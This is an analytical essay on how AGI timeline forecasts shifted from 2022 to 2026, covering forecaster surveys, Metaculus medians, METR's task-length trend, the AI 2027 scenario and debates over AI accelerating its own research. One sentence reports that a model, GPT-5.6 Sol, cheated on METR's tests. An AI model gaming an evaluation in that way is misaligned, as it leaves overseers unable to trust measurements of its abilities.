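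Cotra did not claim much precision and expected her numbers to be volatile. She suspected that she was revising them too slowly, because a large revision makes a forecaster's earlier work look bad. But most of her friends and colleagues believed in short timelines, and in two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

### Samotsvety's two forecasts

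Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with a strong record on questions that resolve within a year, published AGI forecasts before and after ChatGPT's release. In September, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of AGI at 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100. The eleven participating members' answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%. Four months later, Samotsvety (2023) gave 31% by 2030, 50% by 2041, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, based on answers from eight members.

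The chance by late 2042 rose from 32% to slightly over 50%, an implied likelihood ratio of about 2.1. The ratio for 2100 is 1.6. The definition of AGI also changed between the two forecasts. In 2022 it meant AI that transforms the economy as profoundly as cheap substitutes for all human labour would. In 2023 it meant a system that passes an adversarial Turing test, in which judges do their best to tell the machine from a well-educated person with access to experts. The new definition is easier to meet in that it doesn't require any economic change, but harder in that, as the group warned, judges might still unmask a system long after it had become very capable and valuable.

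In the 2022 survey, the same forecasters gave an 81% chance of *transformative* AI by 2100 if no catastrophe came first, and a 73% chance of AGI by then without that condition. After ChatGPT, the forecast for 2100 also rose from 73% to 81%. Changing the question had already produced a difference of that size without any new evidence.

The group said it revised its forecast partly because members had had more time to think, had spent a lot of time using the latest systems, had seen other people build on them, and had noted Microsoft's talks with OpenAI about investing billions more. Their method had also changed. Some members still gave substantial weight to sceptical numbers from Laplace's rule and from semi-informative priors like Davidson's, but the group had mostly stopped starting from the base rate and had moved towards picturing AI progress year by year and estimating the chances of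 a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. Davidson gave 8% by 2036. Moving from that to the group's 31% by 2030 takes a likelihood ratio of at least 5, and the group did not set out evidence that would add up to it.

### Metaculus, release by release

Metaculus runs two long-standing questions about AGI, and reports often confuse them. The easier one asks when a single system will be able to do four tasks, including answering the math section of an American college entrance exam from images and exploring the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one adds a two-hour adversarial Turing test, expert knowledge in many fields, and enough skill with robots to assemble a car from instructions. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported that the median for the easier question had fallen in April 2022. A reader replied that AI had already almost solved the four tasks, and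 that solving them all would fall far short of automating all human work.

No single page tracks both medians, so the table combines Leong's post and its comments, the dated log in New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), the comparison of forecasts in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The New Savanna post doesn't name the question it follows, but its dates fit the easier one.

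| Date of forecast | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| August 2020, after GPT-3 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| About March 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 12 April 2022, after Google's PaLM | 2036 | |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | |
| 19 June 2022, after DeepMind's Gato | January 2029 | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022, after ChatGPT | October 2027 | |
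| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

The median for the easier question moved almost 17 years earlier in about a year, and roughly 14 years of that shift came before ChatGPT. ChatGPT itself had little effect. Nine days after its release, the New Savanna log noted that if it had moved the median, it was "not by much." GPT-4 had a clearer effect, though the gap between the last two rows also reflects everything else that happened that winter. Ten days after GPT-4's release, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported forecasts of a little over two years for an easier AGI and about ten years for a harder one.

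The number of years a median moved understates the later revisions, because a median of 2028 can't move 14 years earlier. The time remaining until the median date is a fairer measure. For the harder question, it was about 35 years in spring 2022, 17 or 18 that October and about eight and a half after GPT-4, so it halved before ChatGPT and halved again afterwards. For the easier question, it fell by nearly three quarters and then by half over the same two periods.

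The biggest forecast changes of 2022 followed research announcements that most of the public never noticed. PaLM, in April, was a much larger language model than GPT-3. Gato, in May, was a single network that handled text, images and games. Gato was directly relevant to the easier question, which requires one system to do every task, and some of the change in June may reflect only that this combination no longer seemed unusual.

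The number of forecasters on the question also grew, from 284 to 354 in the month before Leong's first post. If everyone counted equally and all 70 newcomers chose early dates, the median would have moved to about the 38th percentile of the old answers without anyone changing their mind. One reader thought hype and panic on a few websites might have brought the newcomers in. Another pointed out that the median had been even earlier in 2020, had moved 15 years later by late 2021 and had then moved earlier again. Apart from the lack of a successor to GPT-3, nothing that happened in AI between August 2020 and October 2021 seems to justify a 15-year delay. Such swings suggest that a good part of any one movement on this question is noise.

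### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at AI conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. The wording has stayed similar enough that the answers can be compared over time.

| Survey | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
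| December 2024 | 2042 | about 17 |

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the 2016 figure. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey only in September 2026.

The clearest case of a revision that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 is the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the median date moved 13 years earlier in about one year. It had moved only one year earlier in the six years before the 2022 survey, although researchers built GPT-2 and GPT-3 in that period and showed that language models improve predictably with scale. Respondents to the 2022 survey answered that summer, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and respondents to the 2023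 survey answered after both ChatGPT and GPT-4 were available.

The researchers had a mixed record on near-term questions. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the 352 experts in the 2016 survey did remarkably well on the milestones due by 2023, including high school history essays, and were confidently wrong only about the video game Angry Birds. The 2022 respondents did much worse. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* noted that they estimated five years for several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and for at least one that AI had clearly reached before the survey came out. The commenter suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky.

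Sarma and colleagues report that phrasing the same question differently shifts the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the whole change from 2022 to 2023. Changing the definition made a larger difference. In 2023, respondents gave a median date of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today* had noted that the minority of respondents who saw a slightly different phrasing in the 2016 survey gave much later dates.

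Wording is a poor explanation for the change over time, though. If one phrasing always produces dates 12 years later than another, that gap doesn't affect the change between two surveys that use the same phrasing. The answers for full automation also fell between 2022 and 2023, from 2164 to 2116, so the researchers did change their minds. The wording effect does make the dates themselves less reliable. The 2047 median and Cotra's 2040 answer different questions, so comparing them gives almost no evidence about whether AI researchers are more cautious than she is.

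Someone whose forecast date for AGI moves by a decade when the question changes has probably not thought much about the date, and a striking product may move it just as easily.

### How surprising the results were

The benchmark scores Cotra mentioned come from a contest organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2021, forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best score any AI system would reach on four tests by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the tests, MATH and MMLU, also appeared in the extinction-risk tournament.

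| Test | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best score by June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The best score on MATH was about 7% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to rise 6 points in a year, but it rose 43, reaching a level they had not expected until 2025. They were nearly right about a video recognition test and too optimistic about a test of resistance to images designed to fool the system.

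The MATH result in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, is good evidence that forecasters were underestimating language models, because they had made numerical forecasts and the results arrived within a year. It is weaker evidence about AGI timelines. Someone could have expected a score of 50% by 2025 and still have thought AGI was a century away, and reaching that score three years early would give them little reason to shorten their AGI timeline much. The tournament was under way that same summer, and its superforecasters still thought the score that AI later reached on MATH was unlikely, so even a large, recent miss did not lead them to raise their forecasts enough.

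Expectations for ChatGPT are harder to score because few people had written them down. It was a fine-tuned version of a model family that OpenAI already sold to developers. One researcher wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that it was a stronger reason to change his mind than almost anything he had seen from a language model, because he had underestimated how much good prompting and fine-tuning could improve one. Another writer in the same discussion, working from essentially the same observations, raised his estimate of the risk from AI, but his median stayed between 2032 and 2042.

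Many forecasts had already moved by the time GPT-4 came out. Samotsvety's median was 2041 in January 2023, and the forecast on the easier Metaculus question was 2027 in December 2022. Someone who shared those views should not have been surprised by a much better model, and should have changed their forecast little after seeing it.

### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, took up this point in his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). The essay is about concern over AI danger, but its argument applies equally well to timelines. People who accept intellectually that AI will become very powerful often don't feel it until a system impresses them, and they can know this in advance. Carlsmith argued that if you expect to be more worried after seeing the next system, you should be more worried already.

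Bayes' theorem implies that a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2036, but is sure that using next year's model will raise this to 30%, should say 30% today. If they think there is an even chance that the model will raise their estimate to 30% and that otherwise they will stay at 10%, they should say 20%. The rule also means that someone who starts at 10% should think there is at most a 1 in 5 chance that their estimate will ever reach 50%.

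Revisions that always go the same way are suspicious. *Shortening Timelines* reports that its author's median had moved from the 2040s to the 2030s. It notes that his revisions and those of nearly everyone he knew had gone in one direction, and takes this as a sign that the estimates might be biased.

The averaging rule applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed year, which can rise a few times in a row without any error in the forecast. In a good forecast, each quiet year should lower this probability a little, as in Davidson's model, and an occasional breakthrough should raise it a lot. The forecasters were also watching the same events, so a hundred people shortening their timelines together might reflect one surprise. AI progressed faster than most of them had expected, and a person who learns that in several steps will revise several times in the same direction, though they could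 not have known this beforehand.

Cotra's case is harder to excuse on these grounds, because she suspected in August 2022 that her wish to seem consistent was keeping her from updating enough. Under Carlsmith's rule, a forecaster who can name a bias and its direction should correct for it immediately. But Cotra also named a bias in the opposite direction, from the people around her, and did not say which was larger, so it isn't clear which way she should have corrected.

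### Overreaction or late reaction

One argument that people overreacted is based on the timing of the survey answers. The evidence that language models improve with scale was public by 2020, and the surprise on MATH came in June 2022. On this argument, nothing happened between that summer and the autumn of 2023 that was important enough to specialists to justify moving the median forecast 13 years earlier, so the researchers must have been responding to what they could suddenly try for themselves and to everyone around them talking about it. In a reply to Leong's March 2023 post, one reader forecast that AGI would not arrive within ten years, or by 2033, and that a bubble would grow as companies found new uses for deep learning.

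The easier Metaculus question is the best evidence that forecasters shortened their timelines too much. After GPT-4, its median was January 2026. That month passed without any system meeting the conditions, and by July 2026 the median was August 2028, about where it had been a month before ChatGPT. At least the last drop in the median, then, went too far. Part of the reason may be that nobody has much reason to build one system that does all the required tasks and to prove it in the required way. But forecasters could have allowed for that, and in 2021 many apparently had.

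The forecast on the harder question has held up better. Its median was 2040 in October 2022, October 2031 after GPT-4, and October 2032 in July 2026. If novelty had caused the change, the date should have drifted back as the novelty wore off. The researchers' median didn't drift back either, and by December 2024, two years after ChatGPT, it had moved another five years earlier. These forecasts don't prove that AGI will come in the 2030s, since the forecasters could all be wrong together, but they count against the idea that the 2023 revisions were a temporary reaction.

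A late reaction fits the researchers' answers better. Their median barely moved during six years of rapid progress and then jumped, as one would expect from busy people who rarely think about the question and updated all at once when something made them consider it. Their 2022 forecasts of near-term milestones proved too slow within months, so they were not well informed about where AI already stood. The 13-year correction may still be wrong, but there was little reason to trust the old median.

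ChatGPT did provide some evidence that the papers had not. Cotra had counted the lack of popular products as a reason for longer timelines, and a reader had told her that large companies were holding their models back for fear of embarrassment. Within months of her post, the reader looked right. By January 2023, anyone who had lengthened their timeline in August 2022 because of the missing products had to drop that adjustment. They also had to expect more investment, which leads to earlier dates in every forecast based on compute. Cotra had ranked the lack of products as a minor reason, so the change might justify bringing a median forward by a year or two. The median on the easier Metaculus question moved by about that much in the winter after ChatGPT.

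## Forecasts that respond to the task-length trend, 2025 to 2026

Forecasters who shortened their timelines in 2022 and 2023 were mostly reacting to benchmark scores and products they had tried. Since March 2025, they have also had a measured trend to start from. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported that the length of software task the best AI systems can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Many forecasters now use that rate as their default, but they disagree about how much to adjust it for the faster progress since 2023.

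### How METR measures task length

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, where Kwa and colleagues did the work, hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same task six times, scores the runs automatically, and fits a curve to the results on all the tasks:

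log odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length)

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

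The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a full day of a professional's work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and the people it times know as little about the project as a new hire would.

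Toby Ord, whose extinction estimates appear above, compared the 50% horizon with the harder standard of 80% success in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212, but the 80% horizon was about 14 months behind. That lag is two doublings, so a model's 80% horizon was roughly a quarter of its 50% horizon.

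### The long-run rate and the recent one

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and measured 14 models again. The table shows the doubling time in days, with 95% intervals where METR gave them.

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

At 196 days per doubling, horizons grow 3.6-fold a year. At 131 days they grow about sevenfold, and at 89 days about 17-fold.

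There is good evidence that progress has sped up. In the revised fit since 2023, the confidence interval for the doubling time excludes the long-run figure of 196 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is more than a fivefold increase, compared with the 2.6-fold increase expected at the long-run rate.

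The 89-day figure deserves less trust. It depends on a handful of models, METR gave no interval for it, and anyone who picks a starting year after seeing the data can find a period of fast growth. It also depends on the choice of tasks, since the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days before METR revised them. The same revision cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

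In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 before that, so progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than usual. He had earlier seen reasonably compelling arguments that task lengths might reach eight hours by August 2025, and he lowered his expectations when they didn't.

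How far forecasters should extend the faster trend also depends on what caused it. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to train models on them with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct results. The speed-up may therefore not carry over to other work, and it may fade once developers can no longer increase the computing used for this training faster than the rest of their computing.

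One simple compromise is to give equal weight to the long-run rate (1.9 doublings a year) and the rate since 2024 (4.1 a year), which gives 3.0 doublings a year, or one every four months. That is a reasonable assumption for coding over the next year or two. The long-run rate should count for more in a forecast reaching into the 2030s, since it has lasted through several changes in how developers build models.

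### A projection under each rate

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, defines a working day as 8 hours, a week as 40, a month as 167 and a year as 2,000. The table below starts from Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 320 minutes in late November 2025 and gives the date when the horizon would reach each length.

| Task length | 196 days per doubling | 4 months | 89 days |
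|---|---|---|---|
| Working day | March 2026 | February 2026 | January 2026 |
| Working week | June 2027 | November 2026 | August 2026 |
| Working month | July 2028 | July 2027 | February 2027 |
| Working year | June 2030 | October 2028 | December 2027 |

The rates give nearly the same date for tasks that take a working day, but their dates for tasks that take a working year are two and a half years apart. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025, a doubling time of 196 days gives tasks that take a working month in February 2029. Starting from Opus 4.5 at the same rate gives a date seven months earlier. Kwa and colleagues had forecast that AI would complete month-long tasks within five years of March 2025.

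It is no longer easy to tell from measurements which of these columns is more accurate. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR added the model to its chart in May 2026. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 to that month gives about 10 hours at the 196-day rate and about 19 at the 89-day rate, both within the interval. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, a reading of 16 hours is only about twice as probable at the faster rate as at the slower one. The true ratio may be higher, since 16 hours was a minimum.

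In June, METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### What the hours mean

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. At the long-run rate, that would shift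 every date in the projection by nearly eight months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

METR (2026) reported other weak points in March. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% when METR left out the publicly available tasks, though the model's high scores on them looked legitimate. METR also suggested that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

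The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal gains in ability. They fitted a curve to METR's data that assumes only that difficulty for AI rises with task length, and it predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line. On their curve, difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

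Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential trend. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the rescaled results almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its time units are misleading. This is reassuring for extending the trend, but less so for forecasting when it will reach, say, a working year. The conversion from ability to hours is based on tasks no longer than about 30 hours, and beyond that length difficulty might rise steeply or hardly at all.

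### AI 2027 and its critics

The best-known forecast to use the trend came from the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027. The supporting forecast gave substantial weight to a version of METR's trend in which each doubling of task length takes less time than the one before.

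In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published the main technical critique, which concentrated on this accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the starting point has little influence. A system with a one-hour horizon would reach a working year in about 27 months, and one with a one-minute horizon in about 33. At a constant four months per doubling, the gap between them would be two years. A forecast that hardly depends on how good present systems are makes poor use of the measurements, and titotal also saw little evidence for the curve. METR had compared an exponential with a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity in finite time, and the exponential fitted the results for models up to March 2025 much better.

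Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, accepted some of the criticisms but defended the shape of the curve. A system that can do everything a person can has no limit on the length of its tasks, so its horizon must eventually outgrow any exponential. The step from one-year to two-year projects may also require fewer new skills than the step from one week to two. This is good reason to expect the curve to bend eventually, but not by any particular date, and the bend is the main reason a forecast comes out early. In August 2026, the group itself listed the disagreement over acceleration as one of the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

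### New data and new assumptions

After *AI 2027*, the group's dates first moved later and then earlier. The milestones also changed, so the dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI takes over AI research, in the scenario | 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
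| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo's median | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, all the authors | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so good that the company developing it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher meets a similar test for research and is harder to build, yet the November forecast gave it an earlier date than Kokotajlo had given the automated coder in April.

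Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four reasons for the April change. They switched to METR's revised tasks, added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

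Only the results for new models were new evidence about AI. The revised tasks gave a better measurement of models the group already knew about. The lower requirement was a judgement, and the shorter doubling time came partly from the new results and revised tasks and partly from the group's reanalysis of old data.

A simplified calculation shows how much the last two changes matter. If Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, or 80 minutes, reaching three working years takes about 12.1 doublings, or 67 months at 5.5 months each. Shortening the doubling time to 4 months cuts the wait by about 18 months, and lowering the requirement to one year cuts it by another 6. The group's model gives earlier dates because it includes AI speeding up its own development, but the comparison suggests that the shorter doubling time had roughly three times the effect of the lower requirement.

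Lowering the requirement from three years to one is hard to assess because no one has observed an automated coder, so there is little evidence for either figure. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. An impressive model is also weak evidence about how much further there is to go. Kokotajlo could reasonably have concluded that Opus 4.6 was more capable than its measured horizon suggested, but that would be a reason to raise the estimate of AI's current ability, not to lower the requirement.

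The August update tried to avoid the problem by adding other ways to estimate when coding will be automated. Lifland and colleagues preferred a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They estimated how long the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 takes to double. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, for example, the excess is 0.5, and one doubling makes them twice as fast. They extended this trend to the uplift an automated coder would provide. They also made estimates using company revenue. Their dates became only slightly earlier, though they felt somewhat more confident in them.

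### The revision of November 2026

In November the group made a much larger change, mostly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal information, including data on unreleased models. The investigation took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR found that scores for Anthropic's models on a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

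In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these findings into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. METR had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which they added to the normal pace of 1. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. The team responded by estimating the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

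| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point of improvement on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
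| Tom Davidson's toy model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

A result to which a model gave less than 4% is strong evidence against the model, and could favour a rival that predicted the result by a factor of 25 or more. But the 1.7 is an estimate. METR would not have been surprised if the overall rate of progress had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at 1.3 the part due to AI would be only about 1.24. The model's output is also sensitive to its inputs. Requiring its runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 as well moved the dates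 later. February 2027 is therefore the least reliable date, and the spread from mid-2027 to mid-2028 in the other methods better reflects the evidence.

Outsiders can't check much of that evidence. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the information METR found most useful for its conclusions, and that much of this information had more than one plausible interpretation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included.

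Mowshowitz had expected METR's findings and thought many forecasters should have updated months earlier. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* he nonetheless put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. He also noted that small changes in an exponential's growth rate can shift a forecast date a long way. His position seems better supported. The November evidence justifies a large increase in the probability of very rapid progress in 2027, but it is a weak basis for making that the expected outcome, because it covers one company over one year, is measured with an index, and is interpreted largely through redacted material.

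### Benchmark tasks and real research

Some critics think the chart is misleading because its tasks are too neatly defined. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared forecasts built on METR's horizons with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He found that the systems handle much shorter tasks in practice, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. He also found that the gap between the forecasts and actual use is widening.

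The main data are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also differed widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

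Fitting METR's kind of curve through OpenAI's two points for each month gives a rough real-work horizon:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points per month are weak evidence, and the 80% figures are well outside the range OpenAI reported. Still, they suggest that both sides are partly right. The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to the rate Lifland and Kokotajlo assume, while the 80% horizon barely changed, as Naam argues. Agents became more likely to succeed at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

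The level is also far below METR's, since Mythos Preview's 16 hours is about seven times 2.2 hours, or nearly three doublings. If the horizon on real work stays a constant fraction of the benchmark horizon, every date in the earlier projection moves about a year later, at four months per doubling. If the reliable horizon has stalled, as the 80% figures may indicate, the extrapolation fails for any job in which mistakes have serious consequences. Research may tolerate more failure than most jobs, because a researcher can discard a bad run. The 50% horizon would then be more relevant to forecasts of automated research than to forecasts of the wider economy.

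### Forecasts that stayed close to the slow rates

Other groups watched the same rise in horizons and changed their dates little. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel gave 2050 as its median year for AGI, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, so its unconditional median must be later. By May, AI had nearly reached the 80% time horizon that the panel forecast for the end of 2026. In the institute's earlier tournament, forecasts of AI progress also proved too slow, and long-run estimates barely changed in response. A forecaster whose short-run model has failed twice in the same direction should put less weight on the long-run dates that depend on it, although missing one benchmark forecast does not refute a date of 2050.

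The Metaculus median for the harder AGI question has even moved a year later since GPT-4, as described above, while horizons rose from under four minutes to at least 16 hours. This is partly because the question also covers robotics and a long Turing test, neither of which METR measures. The time remaining until the median date fell by more than two years over a period of more than three years.

The most developed case for a slow base rate is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which Nguyen and Fithian contrast with *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor's reference class is general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to change the economy. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around them, some forty years after the first power stations. On this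 view, a rising time horizon speeds up only the first step, building better models. People still have to turn those models into useful products, learn to use them and reorganise their work, and they move especially slowly where mistakes could kill someone.

The AI Futures Project answered that people have adopted AI much faster than earlier technologies, often without waiting for their employers' approval. It also argued that the feedback loop it worries about happens inside a few AI companies, which can automate their own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. OpenAI's figures support the point about speed. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. But OpenAI also says people remain central to its research.

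The two sides are therefore partly forecasting different events. The spread of electricity is a sensible reference class for automating most jobs, but a poor one for automating research at a company that builds the tools and wants to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would still apply to such a company if its research depended on slow steps that AI can't shorten. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

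Sarma and colleagues propose two observations that should lead people with long timelines to revise their assumptions: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. OpenAI's agents had not reached the first milestone in October, when they still failed more than half the time on research tasks of two to four hours.

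## Evidence counted twice

Forecasters count evidence twice when they use the same fact to choose a prior and then to update it. In the American death rates, for example, being 75 or older has a likelihood ratio of about 10, which raises the chance of dying within the year from 0.87% to 8.2%. A forecaster who starts from 8.2%, the rate among people that old, and applies the ratio again gets 47%.

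Once a fact has been used to choose the base rate, its likelihood ratio within that group should be 1. For example, if the base rate is the yearly death rate among people 75 or older, learning that a member of the group is at least 75 adds nothing, because that is true of everyone in it, whether or not they die that year. Counting a fact twice squares its likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 2 acts like 4 and a ratio of 10 acts like 100.

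Double counting is easy to see in a table of deaths but harder to see in an AI forecast, where the prior is often a judgement and the forecaster may have had many facts in mind when making it. One test is to imagine that a fact had been different. If the prior would also have been different, it already includes that fact.

### Growth in AI research

Davidson estimated a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, counting each year as one attempt. He raised this to 7.9% because he assumed AI research was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% in a typical field. The increase is justified only if the 4.2% describes a field growing at the typical rate. Someone who already considered AI's rapid growth when choosing the starting number should stay at 4.2%.

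| Growth already assumed in the 4.2% | AGI by 2036, once 11% growth counts |
|---|---|
| 4.3% a year | 7.9% |
| 8.6% a year | 5.1% |
| 11% a year | 4.2% |

The same assumption affects the compute version of the prior, because Davidson's main method for that version converts research effort into compute. If the starting number already included 11% growth, the method gives about 5% instead of about 10%.

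Davidson tried to keep growth in research effort out of his starting number. He chose the number by considering a serious field making a sustained effort, without asking how large the effort was, and brought in the growth rate afterwards. He advises readers to give the yearly version more weight if, when choosing their own number, they had already allowed for fast growth or had in mind other fields whose research effort grew unusually quickly. He thinks the double counting is insignificant in his own case.

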